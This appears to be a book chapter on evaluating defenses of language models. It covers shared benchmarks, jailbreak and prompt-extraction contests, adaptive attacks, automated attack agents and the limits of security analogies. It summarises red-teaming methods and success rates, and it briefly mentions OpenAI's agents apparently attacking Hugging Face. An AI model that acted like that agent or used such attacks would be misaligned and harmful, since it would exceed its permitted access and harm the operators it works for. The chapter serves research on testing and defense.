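Peters-Gill and colleagues used AgentDojo's shared tasks to compare five models, but the benchmark's attacks may have been too weak to reveal much about the strongest model. Researchers have argued for years about whether a field learns more from shared tests or from attackers who choose their own methods. The best argument for shared tests comes from speech recognition, where researchers long worked without them.

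### How speech researchers came to share a test

In 1969 John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs, complained in a published letter that people working on speech recognition built impressive demonstrations and learned little from them. Each team chose its own speakers and vocabulary, so nobody could tell whose system was better. When DARPA, the US military's research agency, began a new speech program in the mid-1980s, its manager Charles Wayne insisted on a common test. All the teams trained their systems on the same recordings. A government standards laboratory, now called the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), then scored the systems on recordings the teams had not heard.

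The usual score was the word error rate,

(S + D + I) / N,

where S is the number of words the program got wrong, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words actually spoken. If someone says "the cat sat down" and the program writes "the cat sat on town", it has added one word and got another wrong, so the rate is 2/4, or 50%.

The teams met regularly to compare results and explain their methods. Error rates fell year after year, and researchers in translation, document search and other language tasks adopted the same arrangement, now known as the common task method. Faster computers and larger collections of recordings also helped, so nobody can say how much of the progress came from the shared test. But the neutral scorer solved the problem Pierce had described, because teams could no longer impress sponsors with demonstrations they had designed themselves.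 Designers of language-model defenses who test only against their own attacks are in much the same position as speech researchers were in 1969.

### Data, code and a contest

Donoho (2023) argues in *Data Science at the Singularity* that a field needs shared data and shared code that anyone can rerun, as well as a ranking. He calls it "frictionless reproducibility" when all three are available at once, ideally through a single line of code. A researcher can then rerun another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it, change something and post the new score.

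Donoho thinks these habits explain recent progress in artificial intelligence better than any particular technique does. He points out that contests brought large improvements in recognizing faces, fingerprints and voices long before deep learning. He thinks other methods would also have improved if they had received the same money and competition, though nobody can test this.

A field slows down when it lacks shared data, shared code, or an agreed task with a ranking. The million-dollar Netflix contest, which ended in 2009, had shared data and a ranking, but teams did not have to share their code, so others couldn't build on it directly. Medical researchers often can't share patients' records. Scientists who share data and code but have no agreed task lack a common number to improve. Donoho also warns that researchers may learn nothing from a contest alone, since a team can win a close one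 through random adjustments that happened to suit the test.

By this standard, research on jailbreaks does poorly. MLCommons keeps its attack prompts private, and Kurakin and colleagues found that almost nobody shares trained attackers, both for understandable reasons. Even published code often fails to run. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) collected 211 varied papers on image defenses that came with code for *AutoAdvExBench*, but could reproduce only 46, or 22%. Most of the others needed outdated software or lacked instructions, and the team gave up on each after a few hours. For comparison, *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) cites an analysis of psychology studies in which 31% of the workflows could be reproduced. The two figures rest on different standards, but robustness research was clearly still hard to reproduce.

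The record of image defenses is therefore an imperfect test of Donoho's theory, but it still counts against the strongest version of the theory. RobustBench supplied a common dataset, downloadable classifiers and a standard attack, and the top scores levelled off anyway, so researchers can learn from a shared test that they are stuck without learning what to try next.

### Why rankings often survive heavy reuse

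Thousands of researchers have used the same few test sets, and each new model builds on earlier ones that scored well. After a while, the leading models might just be the ones that happen to suit those test sets. Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht discuss this concern in their machine learning textbook.

Suppose a test set has n examples and researchers write k programs before seeing any scores. Leaving out constants, chance will push the scores off by at most about

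√(log k / n).

If researchers choose each program after seeing the earlier scores, the error can grow to about

√(k / n).

With 10,000 examples and 1,000 programs, the first formula gives an error of about 3 percentage points and the second about 32. Someone could produce errors of that size by submitting sets of random answers, keeping the sets that scored better than chance and combining them by vote. The score would rise even though the program had learned nothing about the pictures.

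In practice, researchers' reuse of test sets seems to do far less damage. In 2019 Recht and three colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, following the original procedures as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the programs' ranking hardly changed. The programs that did best on the old tests generally lost the least. If years of reuse had caused the drop, the newest programs should have lost the most, so the new pictures were probably just a little harder.

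Hardt and Recht give two reasons why rankings remain reliable. Most researchers only check whether they have beaten the best score so far, which tells them little about individual test examples. Successful programs also resemble each other and make many of the same mistakes, so luck affects their scores about equally.

Both reasons assume that future inputs will come from roughly the same source as the test, but an attacker's inputs need not. Even so, in Nasr and colleagues' results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the ranking of defenses under static attacks partly held under an adaptive attack. PIGuard and MELON stopped every static attack and also did best against the adaptive one. Across the seven defenses and the undefended agent, the two rankings have a correlation of about 0.83. However, the defenses lost most of their protection under the adaptive attack. Eight cases on one model are thin evidence,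 but they suggest that a static test can sometimes identify the better defense while badly overstating how good it is.

### The case for smaller problems

In February 2025, Schwinn and colleagues argued that researchers had wasted much of the previous decade by pursuing the wrong objectives. They thought designers of image defenses had chased better scores and neglected rigorous, standardized testing. They feared that language-model researchers would do the same, with worse consequences because people now use these models for real work.

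One proposal is to split the vague aim of a "safe" model into problems that researchers can measure. A team would test one kind of harm at a time, beginning with simple ones such as slurs. It would prefer open models, because a company can change a commercial model between tests, and outsiders can't compute its gradients. Public leaderboards would then let others compare and challenge the results.

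Schwinn and colleagues also thought that language-model research was unlikely to get outside audits like those that had exposed weak image defenses. This forecast was wrong, as Nasr and colleagues audited twelve defenses later the same year. But the worry behind the forecast was reasonable, because few research groups could repeat such a large audit for every new defense. A good standard test would at least rule out the weakest defenses first.

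The group promised to review its recommendations after a year, but no review seems to have appeared by October 2026. Schwinn has since worked on *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a shared toolbox for robustness experiments that supplies part of the common code Donoho wants. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by Schwinn and others, concludes that the automatic judges behind many leaderboards do not measure robustness reliably. That finding strengthens the case for starting with harms that software can check exactly, and it makes any leaderboard that depends on a language model's opinion less credible.

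### Two reasons to study attacks

Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr published their own diagnosis in the same month. The paper's 2026 revision has a more pessimistic title, *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. They argue that language models have made the problems harder to define, solve and evaluate.

Research on "unlearning" shows how the definition of a problem can become less precise. The original task was to remove the influence of one training example, so that the result is indistinguishable from a model that never saw it. Researchers found exact solutions for small classifiers. With language models, they now try to remove everything a model knows about biological weapons while keeping its knowledge of biology. Nobody can say exactly which facts to remove and which to keep, and training a comparison model without the dangerous material costs too much.

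Jailbreaks have a similar problem. In image attacks, the attacker may change a picture only within a set limit, because a model that says "dog" is right if the attacker has turned the cat into a dog. Text has no natural limit, since a model should refuse to give certain answers whatever the user types. Yet some successful jailbreaks reveal no weakness, such as when a user types out a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it. Rando and colleagues list seven such difficulties across six areas of research, and all but one apply to jailbreaks.

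Rando and colleagues discuss the opposite view, that jailbreaks might be easier to prevent than adversarial pictures. A classifier has to label some pictures as cats and others as guacamole, whereas a model should never explain how to build a bomb. But attackers can break a dangerous question into harmless ones, which makes "never" hard to define and to test. Another objection is that researchers are finally working on real security instead of toy problems, so slow progress is to be expected. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models are harder to attack, but think that most of the improvement is in average behavior and that the worst case has barely changed.

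They then distinguish two good reasons to study attacks, which are to find real vulnerabilities and to understand how attacks and defenses work. They want researchers to state which purpose each paper serves and reviewers to judge it accordingly. Showing that a widely used model can be manipulated into causing clear and immediate harm is useful even without an exact measure of harmfulness. Researchers who want to advance understanding should choose a formal problem that others can study rigorously, such as the one the pixel limit once provided for images.

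Both groups blame poor testing for the lack of progress, but they would change different things. Schwinn and colleagues put more weight on shared tests and tools, and would steer the field towards problems those tests can measure. Rando and colleagues put more weight on why a researcher is doing the work, which leaves room for attacks that don't fit a leaderboard. The difference matters to reviewers, because asking for a standard benchmark score would improve a paper about a general defense but add little to a paper about one alarming flaw in a popular assistant.

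Rando and colleagues also claim that if researchers can't solve carefully limited problems, they are unlikely to solve larger, vaguer ones. That is plausible for the robustness of a model by itself. It is less convincing for whole systems, because CaMeL's designers limited what a fooled model could do, and they did so without first making any model harder to fool.

### Ciphers compete in public

Security research has had successful shared contests too, including those run by cryptographers. In 1997 NIST invited proposals for a new encryption standard and specified the key and block sizes. The following year it accepted 15 designs, all of them public. Cryptographers, including many who had designed rival entries, then spent two years attacking them. They found weaknesses in one design, MAGENTA, at the same conference where its designers presented it.

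NIST narrowed the candidates to five finalists in 1999 and in 2000 chose Rijndael, a Belgian design that is now the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Nobody had broken any of the five, so NIST also compared how fast they ran and how much memory they needed. It could use ordinary benchmarks for speed, with the same measurements for every entry, but it relied on whatever attacks anyone could think of to test security.

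The attackers still had ways to measure partial progress. AES, like other ciphers of its type, repeats a scrambling step called a round, and the version with the shortest key uses ten rounds. During the competition, the best attacks broke versions with up to seven. The remaining three rounds gave a rough margin of safety, and cryptographers could publish better attacks on shortened versions long before anyone threatened the full cipher. They also agreed that any method requiring less computation than trying every key counts as a break, even if it still requires too much to run in practice. These are the kind of well-defined sub-problems that both position papers recommend.

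In 2016 NIST opened a similar process for methods that should withstand quantum computers. Sixty-nine candidates entered the first round, and outsiders broke several within weeks. One candidate, SIKE, reached the fourth round in July 2022. At the end of that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published an attack that recovered a key in about an hour on a single processor core, and SIKE's designers conceded that it was insecure. The attack used a theorem from 1997, and researchers had been studying the mathematical problem behind SIKE since 2011.

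NIST had kept SIKE under review instead of standardizing it, so researchers broke it before it could become a standard. But the design had survived more than ten years of expert attention with a fatal flaw. Surviving a public contest is better evidence of security than passing a fixed test, but a design can survive because nobody has tried the right attack.

The competitions resemble a machine learning benchmark in that the target is public and stays fixed while people work on it, and everyone agrees in advance on what would count as success. Unlike a benchmark, they let attackers use any method. A serious break normally eliminates an entry regardless of its other results, so protecting 99% of messages would not be enough.

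### Open contests for attacking language models

Several contests have borrowed parts of this form. In HackAPrompt, held in 2023, about 2,800 people sent more than 600,000 attack prompts to three language models. On most levels they had to make the model print a fixed phrase, so software could check the result without a judge. But printing that phrase does no harm, so the organizers learned little about how useful a real jailbreak would be.

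Gray Swan ran a larger contest in spring 2025, with support from AISI. Nearly 2,000 people launched 1.8 million attacks on 22 AI agents in simulated jobs. More than 60,000 of the attacks, about 3%, made an agent break its rules. Gray Swan then turned a selection of the successful attacks into a benchmark, on which nearly all the agents broke most of the rules tested within 100 attempts.

In these contests, people compete only by attacking the models. A company whose model loses can patch it and keep selling it, and the public can't inspect most of the models. A 2024 contest at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning, was more like the cipher competitions. Teams first built defenses to stop a language model from revealing a secret, then attacked each other's defenses. They held more than 137,000 attack conversations and broke every defense at least once.

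That contest would have had no winner under the cryptographers' rule. To compare language-model defenses, organizers therefore need a graded score, such as how many attempts or hours skilled attackers needed to break each one. Shared targets and a common log of attempts make such a score possible, which is a good reason to keep holding contests even when everyone expects the attackers to win.

Their results also become outdated quickly. Kurakin and colleagues found that recorded attacks had almost stopped working on newer models. Sander Schulhoff, who organized HackAPrompt, now argues in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit* that most people should stop doing offensive red-teaming research. Another demonstration that a chatbot can be fooled does add little, but a contest can still be very useful if it compares two defenses under equal pressure or finds an attack nobody had considered.

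### A benchmark for attackers

Carlini, Rando and Tramèr have also tried to turn the security researcher's job into a benchmark. AutoAdvExBench gives a language model the code of an image defense and 1,000 images, and asks it to alter them so that the defended classifier mislabels them. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, no pixel value may change by more than the usual 8/255. The model may use any method and any number of attempts. Software counts the classifier's mistakes, so no judge has to interpret the results.

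The benchmark contains 51 working versions of defenses from the 46 papers that the team could reproduce. Another 24 are published defenses that the teachers of a Google course on testing robustness had rewritten to make them easy to study. The main score is the number of defenses for which the attack cuts accuracy to less than half its ordinary level.

Existing general-purpose coding agents broke none of the 51 defenses. The team then built an agent that followed the steps of a human attacker. It got the defense running, found a way to compute a gradient, tried a single gradient step and then ran a full search. Attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense.

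| Model | Course exercises broken (of 24) | Research defenses broken (of 51) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 | 6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 | 11 |

(One caption in the paper gives 9 instead of 6 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually failed early. It got 31 of the 51 defenses running in the required form and obtained a gradient for 22, but only 13 single-step attacks and 11 full attacks worked. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the programming library TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that version didn't have.

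The contrast between the two sets shows that results on simplified problems can mislead. The exercises contain the same kinds of defense as the research code, but in cleaner code, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke three-quarters of the exercises and only about one in eight of the research defenses. The two models' ranking also reversed between the sets, although with so few defenses that could be chance. A researcher who had tested the models only on the exercises would have greatly overestimated how close they were to doing an expert's work. Schwinn and colleagues' narrow tests carry the same risk. Researchers can guard against it by checking now and then whether success on the simple problem carries over to the real one.

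The scores have weaknesses. During training, a model might have seen published attacks on some of the defenses, although showing a model the relevant attack paper did not help it much. Carlini and colleagues also caution that beating their copy of a defense doesn't prove the original is broken, because they may have simplified it or chosen poor settings. The results date from early 2025 and are weak evidence about current models, which are much better at working with unfamiliar code.

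If a model solved most of the benchmark, designers would have an automatic attacker that, unlike AutoAttack, analyzes each new defense before choosing its method. Carlini and colleagues suggest building a similar test for jailbreak defenses, but they consider that field too young for one.

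## Where does the comparison with computer security fail?

The cipher contests worked partly because cryptographers agreed on what counted as a break, and because designers could try to repair a cipher once they learned of one. Developers of language models have more trouble agreeing on what counts as a break and repairing the model afterward. Some of the security field's habits also have faults that matter whatever engineers are protecting.

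### Repairing a program and repairing a model

Suppose a program reserves space for a name of 200 characters, and an attacker takes control of the program by entering 300. An engineer can find the line of code that copies the name and add a check on its length. The check stops every overlong name, including ones nobody has tried, and the engineer can read the nearby code to see what else the change affects. Software repairs fail too, but an engineer can usually find the cause.

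A language model has no faulty line of code that a developer can correct to stop a jailbreak. Its behavior depends on billions of numbers, so the developer usually trains it on examples of the jailbreak until it refuses them. Nobody can tell from the new numbers which other requests the model will now answer or refuse. Related attacks may still work, as they did against the trained defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested.

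Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, warn that a repair may also create a new weakness. They offer no measurements, but Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, measured how much resistance to attack can change between versions of a model. They gave each version a secret key to keep private and made 1,000 attempts to extract it, using 16 kinds of attack. The attempts succeeded 4.63% of the time against the November 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.11% of the time against the January 2024 version. For GPT-4o, the success rate fell from 1.01% to 0.20% over its updates. Outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed, so these figures can't establish that a safety repair weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo. Whatever the cause, a customer who tested one version could get a weaker one a few months later under the same name.

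People who run open models often store the weights less precisely to save memory, which can also change how well the model resists attacks. In one supplier's copies of Meta's CodeLlama, the attacks succeeded 18% of the time at full precision and 70% of the time in the most compressed copy. But among the same supplier's copies of Llama 2, the most compressed one leaked the key least often, so users can't predict the effect without testing.

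The difference from software is smaller when the developer repairs a filter instead of the model. The input filter that Peng and colleagues retrained also stopped most altered versions of the jailbreaks.

Flaws were once easier to find in machine learning than in software. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini recalls his surprise that a gradient search could find an image classifier's mistakes automatically, whereas people had to look for the bugs in a compiled program one by one. He says he could tell within two days whether an image defense worked, but thinks nobody could do that for a language model.

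### Proofs need a definition of failure

Security engineers can sometimes prove that a program will never fail in a particular way. *The HACMS program*, which describes a project to remove exploitable bugs from software, gives the example of CompCert, a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions). In 2011 John Regehr reported 325 bugs that he had found in various compilers by feeding them random programs. A few were in CompCert, but only in a part its makers had not yet proved correct and in their description of the hardware. In about six years of processor time, he found none in CompCert's middle stage, where every other compiler he tested had bugs.

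The developers of the CompCert compiler could write down what they wanted to prove, roughly that the compiled program does what the source program does. Nobody has an equivalent statement for "harmful". Carlini asks what mathematical function would equal 1 whenever a model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise. An automatic attack also needs a function that rises gradually as the attack gets closer to working. Researchers have instead used the probability that the model's answer begins with a phrase such as "Sure, here is how to build a bomb". But a model that never begins that way may still answer the question when it is worded differently.

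Even a narrower term than "harmful" causes problems. Evertz and colleagues repeated a published method for detecting hate speech, in which a language model answers a series of questions about a tweet. They tried three versions of GPT-4 because the original paper identified the model only as GPT-4.

| Version | Share of hateful tweets it flagged | Share of flagged tweets that were hateful |
|---|---|---|
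| GPT-4, June 2023 | 82% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview, January 2024 | 41% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | 62% | 88% |

People had labeled one of the tweets, a crude insult to an unvaccinated person, as hateful. The oldest version agreed, but GPT-4.1 called the tweet toxic rather than hateful because it did not incite hatred or violence. Either answer is defensible. More careful instructions would probably make the versions agree more often, but someone would still have to decide what counts as hateful.

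Engineers can prove that software limits an agent's actions, as CaMeL's designers did, without the software having to decide what is harmful.

### Advice that experience can't refute

Security experts often give advice of the form "you are not secure unless you do X". *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) argues that no observation could ever prove such advice wrong. Although a successful attack shows that a system is insecure, no observation can show that it is secure, because a later attack may succeed.

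Let Y be the set of systems that will never suffer a break-in, and X the set of systems that use some protective measure. Two claims about the measure sound alike:

- The measure is enough. Every system that uses it is secure, so X lies inside Y.
- The measure is necessary. Every secure system uses it, so Y lies inside X.

One successful attack on a system that uses a security measure refutes the claim that the measure is sufficient. Refuting the claim that it is necessary would require finding a secure system without it, and nobody can confirm that a system is secure. Herley used a six-letter password at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident, but an expert who says such passwords are unsafe can always reply that nobody has attacked the account yet.

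Herley considers several ways to make security claims refutable. Engineers could define security as meeting a list of goals, which testers can check. But if an attacker succeeds in a way the list did not cover, engineers add a goal, which suggests that the list was not what they really wanted. They could instead claim only that a measure improves security. This is also hard to refute because the benefit may not show until an attack occurs, just as lifeboats make no difference to passengers until a ship sinks. If an attack hits one user in a million each year, researchers would have to watch millions of users for several years to see whether a measure helped.

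Mathematical proofs have this problem too. A proof that a measure is sufficient assumes that attackers can't do certain things, and if that assumption is wrong, a successful attack will reveal the mistake. But a proof that a measure is necessary assumes that attackers can and will do something, and the absence of attacks doesn't show that they can't, however long it lasts.

The demands therefore tend to grow. Each newly imagined attack is a reason to add a measure, and no experience is a reason to remove one. Herley's example is the advice to use a different password for every account. Someone with 100 accounts and random passwords of 40 bits each would have to remember the passwords and which account each belongs to, or

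100 × 40 + log₂(100!) ≈ 4,525 bits,

which is like memorizing the first 1,362 digits of π. Experts also can't rank measures that they justify in this way. Herley cites a survey in which 231 security experts differed widely on which advice matters most.

The same thing could happen to language models. A developer may add refusal training, two filters, account monitoring and identity checks, each in response to a plausible attack, and have no evidence that would justify dropping any of them. Herley thinks such waste matters most when it recurs. A filter that wrongly refuses honest users burdens them every day, whereas most of the work on a proof is done once.

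His partial remedy is to state the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. "A sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague because nobody can tell when the condition holds. Sharma and colleagues came closer by measuring how many of their red team's prompts each layer of their defense stopped. If the output filter had stopped none, the case for it would have been much weaker. This follows the machine learning habit of changing one part and measuring again, but it tests whether the filter stops those prompts, not whether fewer people come to harm. Nobody wants to wait for evidence about actual harm when the weapons could kill thousands.

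Herley's argument is less damaging to threat models than to general warnings. "These safeguards will hold off a novice with $30,000" is a claim that the safeguards are enough, and one such novice could refute it by getting past them. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) recommends developing security claims through counterexamples, as the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos thought theories in science and mathematics develop. Counterexamples help a designer narrow a claim that was too broad, but they don't help a customer decide whether a recommended measure is needed.

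### Errors at the leading security conferences

Security researchers often criticize how machine learning researchers test defenses, but their own experiments have had serious faults. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) examined 30 papers that used machine learning for security work, such as detecting malware or finding flaws in code. The papers came from security's four leading conferences over ten years. Two reviewers checked each paper for ten common errors, and a third settled disputes. Every paper had at least three of the errors, in full or in part.

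*Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2024), a later version, gives the share of papers in which each error was fully present.

| Error | What went wrong | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data did not represent the real problem | 60% |
| Data snooping | Training used information unavailable in practice, such as test data | 57% |
| Lab-only evaluation | Nobody discussed the limits of the system in real use | 47% |
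| Inappropriate measures | The score ignored practical needs, such as few false alarms | 33% |
| Spurious correlations | The program learned an irrelevant clue | 20% |
| Inappropriate baseline | The paper made few or no comparisons with other methods | 20% |
| Inappropriate threat model | The paper ignored attacks on the learning program itself | 17% |
| Label inaccuracy | The "right" answers were wrong or unstable | 10% |
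| Biased parameter selection | The researchers tuned settings on the test set | 10% |
| Base rate fallacy | The researchers forgot how rare attacks are when reading the results | 10% |

Counting partial cases, sampling bias affected 90% of the papers and data snooping affected 73%. More than half used a threat model that was at least partly inappropriate, even though malware detectors face attackers.

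Arp and colleagues showed how such errors can combine. They trained a malware detector on harmless Android apps from Google's store and malicious ones from Chinese stores. It caught 96.4% of the malware. When the malicious apps also came from Google's store, a detector of the same design caught only 84.6%. Google's web address was one of the first detector's five most useful clues that an app was harmless, so that detector had partly learned where apps came from instead of what they did. The second detector's accuracy was only 1.4% lower, so a paper that reported accuracy alone would have hidden most of the problem.

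The 30 papers were examples chosen to cover many topics, not a random sample. But when Arp and colleagues contacted 135 of the papers' authors, all 49 who replied agreed that their paper might have at least one of the errors.

Security researchers kept making methodological errors when they turned to language models. Evertz and colleagues, who include Arp and Quiring, checked 72 papers from security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024 against a new list of nine errors and found at least one in every paper. In 73.6% of the papers, a reader couldn't tell exactly which version of a model the researchers had used, and none of those papers mentioned the problem. The GPT-3.5 Turbo result suggests that this omission matters, because an attack success rate for an unnamed version may be several times too high or too low for the version someone else is using.

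Machine learning students learn to avoid many of these errors, such as letting test data into training. Thinking carefully about attackers does not replace careful statistics, and publication at a top security conference does not guarantee either, as Carlini's one-character break of a published defense also suggests.

### Why companies left their models undefended

Security habits also depend on someone in the company being responsible for handling the threat. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers who built machine learning systems for companies. Nearly half had never heard of adversarial machine learning, and only one had ever put a defense in place.

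Mink and colleagues identify three barriers. The first is that nobody asked the participants to learn about the security of machine learning. Their clients, managers and training courses hardly ever mentioned it, and the research papers were hard to read and harder to apply. Several participants thought the subject had nothing to do with them, including one engineer who said, "I consider computer science and cybersecurity completely separate fields." The only participant with colleagues who specialized in the security of machine learning worked for a defense contractor that regularly saw attacks.

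They also couldn't judge their own risk. Almost none had considered testing a model against attacks before release, and none monitored a model for attacks afterwards. The remaining barriers were within the company. It was often unclear whether the security team or the machine learning team should defend a model, the two teams rarely talked, and few ready-made defenses were available.

The participants were freelancers on one hiring website, and Mink and colleagues warn against generalizing from so few. Ignorance may be only part of the explanation. Many participants forecast sales or property prices, and a company whose model attracts no attackers loses little by leaving it undefended. But most of them had no way of knowing whether their company's model would attract attackers. Developers of large language models do employ red teams, but thousands of smaller companies now build products on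 those models.

### Can an attacker stand in for bad luck?

Carlini thinks deliberate attacks also help predict accidents, such as a model deceiving its user without being asked to. He argues that if a determined attacker can't make the model do this, it won't happen by chance, because the attacker could have used any input that could arise by chance. Adversarial testing is therefore a good way to estimate the worst case.

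Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2023 that security thinking transfers badly to machine learning because a trained model is not an opponent. A bank has to fix a weakness that would cause trouble by chance only once in a thousand years, because a thief will look for it. If nobody is looking for a weakness, it may never matter. A developer who prepares for the worst case anyway may reject a method that would work well in practice.

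Carlini's argument is about an attack that fails, and Pope could accept that such a failure is reassuring. They disagree about whether a model has to behave well in the worst case even when no outsider is trying to cause it. Carlini told his audience of alignment researchers that they want models to meet this standard. Pope's objection implies that ordinary behavior is a better guide than worst-case behavior when nobody, including the model, is searching for the weak point. Carlini's practical advice is closer to Pope's view than his argument is, since he urged the researchers to choose problems they can work on without first solving adversarial examples.

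Carlini's position depends on an attacker who searches everywhere. Real red teams don't, and they can easily miss a rare failure that ordinary use will eventually trigger. Pope's position holds only if models don't search for weaknesses themselves, and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents suggests that some do. One incident doesn't show that trained models are opponents in general, but a developer can't rule out a search for weaknesses just because no person is conducting one.

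In an example from Lin and colleagues, Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. She can add a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, so that Bob will notice if noise has changed a letter. But an eavesdropper who alters the message can calculate a new checksum. To detect that, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key she shares with Bob. As Carlini points out, this code will also catch almost all the noise, but if there is no eavesdropper, sharing a key was unnecessary work.

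### Safety and security as separate aims

In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) trace such disputes to two aims that other industries have long treated separately. Safety work tries to stop a system from harming the world around it, mostly through accidents, while security work protects the system from people who want to misuse or damage it. Safety engineers can estimate the probability of accidents from past data because accidents follow fairly stable patterns, but attackers change their methods, so security engineers prefer to plan for the worst case.

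The two aims lead to different views of the same jailbreak. Critics of jailbreak research say that a chatbot's bomb recipe is usually too naive to be dangerous. From a security viewpoint, the jailbreak is still a failure because it broke a safeguard the developer meant to hold. Qi and colleagues think it makes sense to study the safeguard separately from the harm, because later models will contain more dangerous knowledge.

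They propose that developers and governments state both aims explicitly and judge each measure separately against each aim. Refusal training that any skilled attacker can bypass may still prevent many accidental harms. Similarly, Hendrycks and Dietterich found in 2019 that a defense attackers had already bypassed still helped an image classifier cope with ordinary damage to pictures. Vague wording can also leave a gap in the rules. If researchers ask for "AI safety" regulation and mean it to cover attacks, officials who use the term more narrowly may leave them out. The US National Science Foundation, for example, excluded research on defending against adversaries from one of its programs on safe learning systems.

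Lin and colleagues build on this proposal but sort each case by intent, counting unintended harm as safety and deliberate attacks as security. That gives a funding agency or a regulator a clear rule, though intent can be hard to establish. Qi and colleagues had already pointed to users who provoke a chatbot out of curiosity or for fun. The attack on Hugging Face is even harder to classify. No person intended it, which would make it a safety failure, but Hugging Face had to respond as it would to any other break-in.
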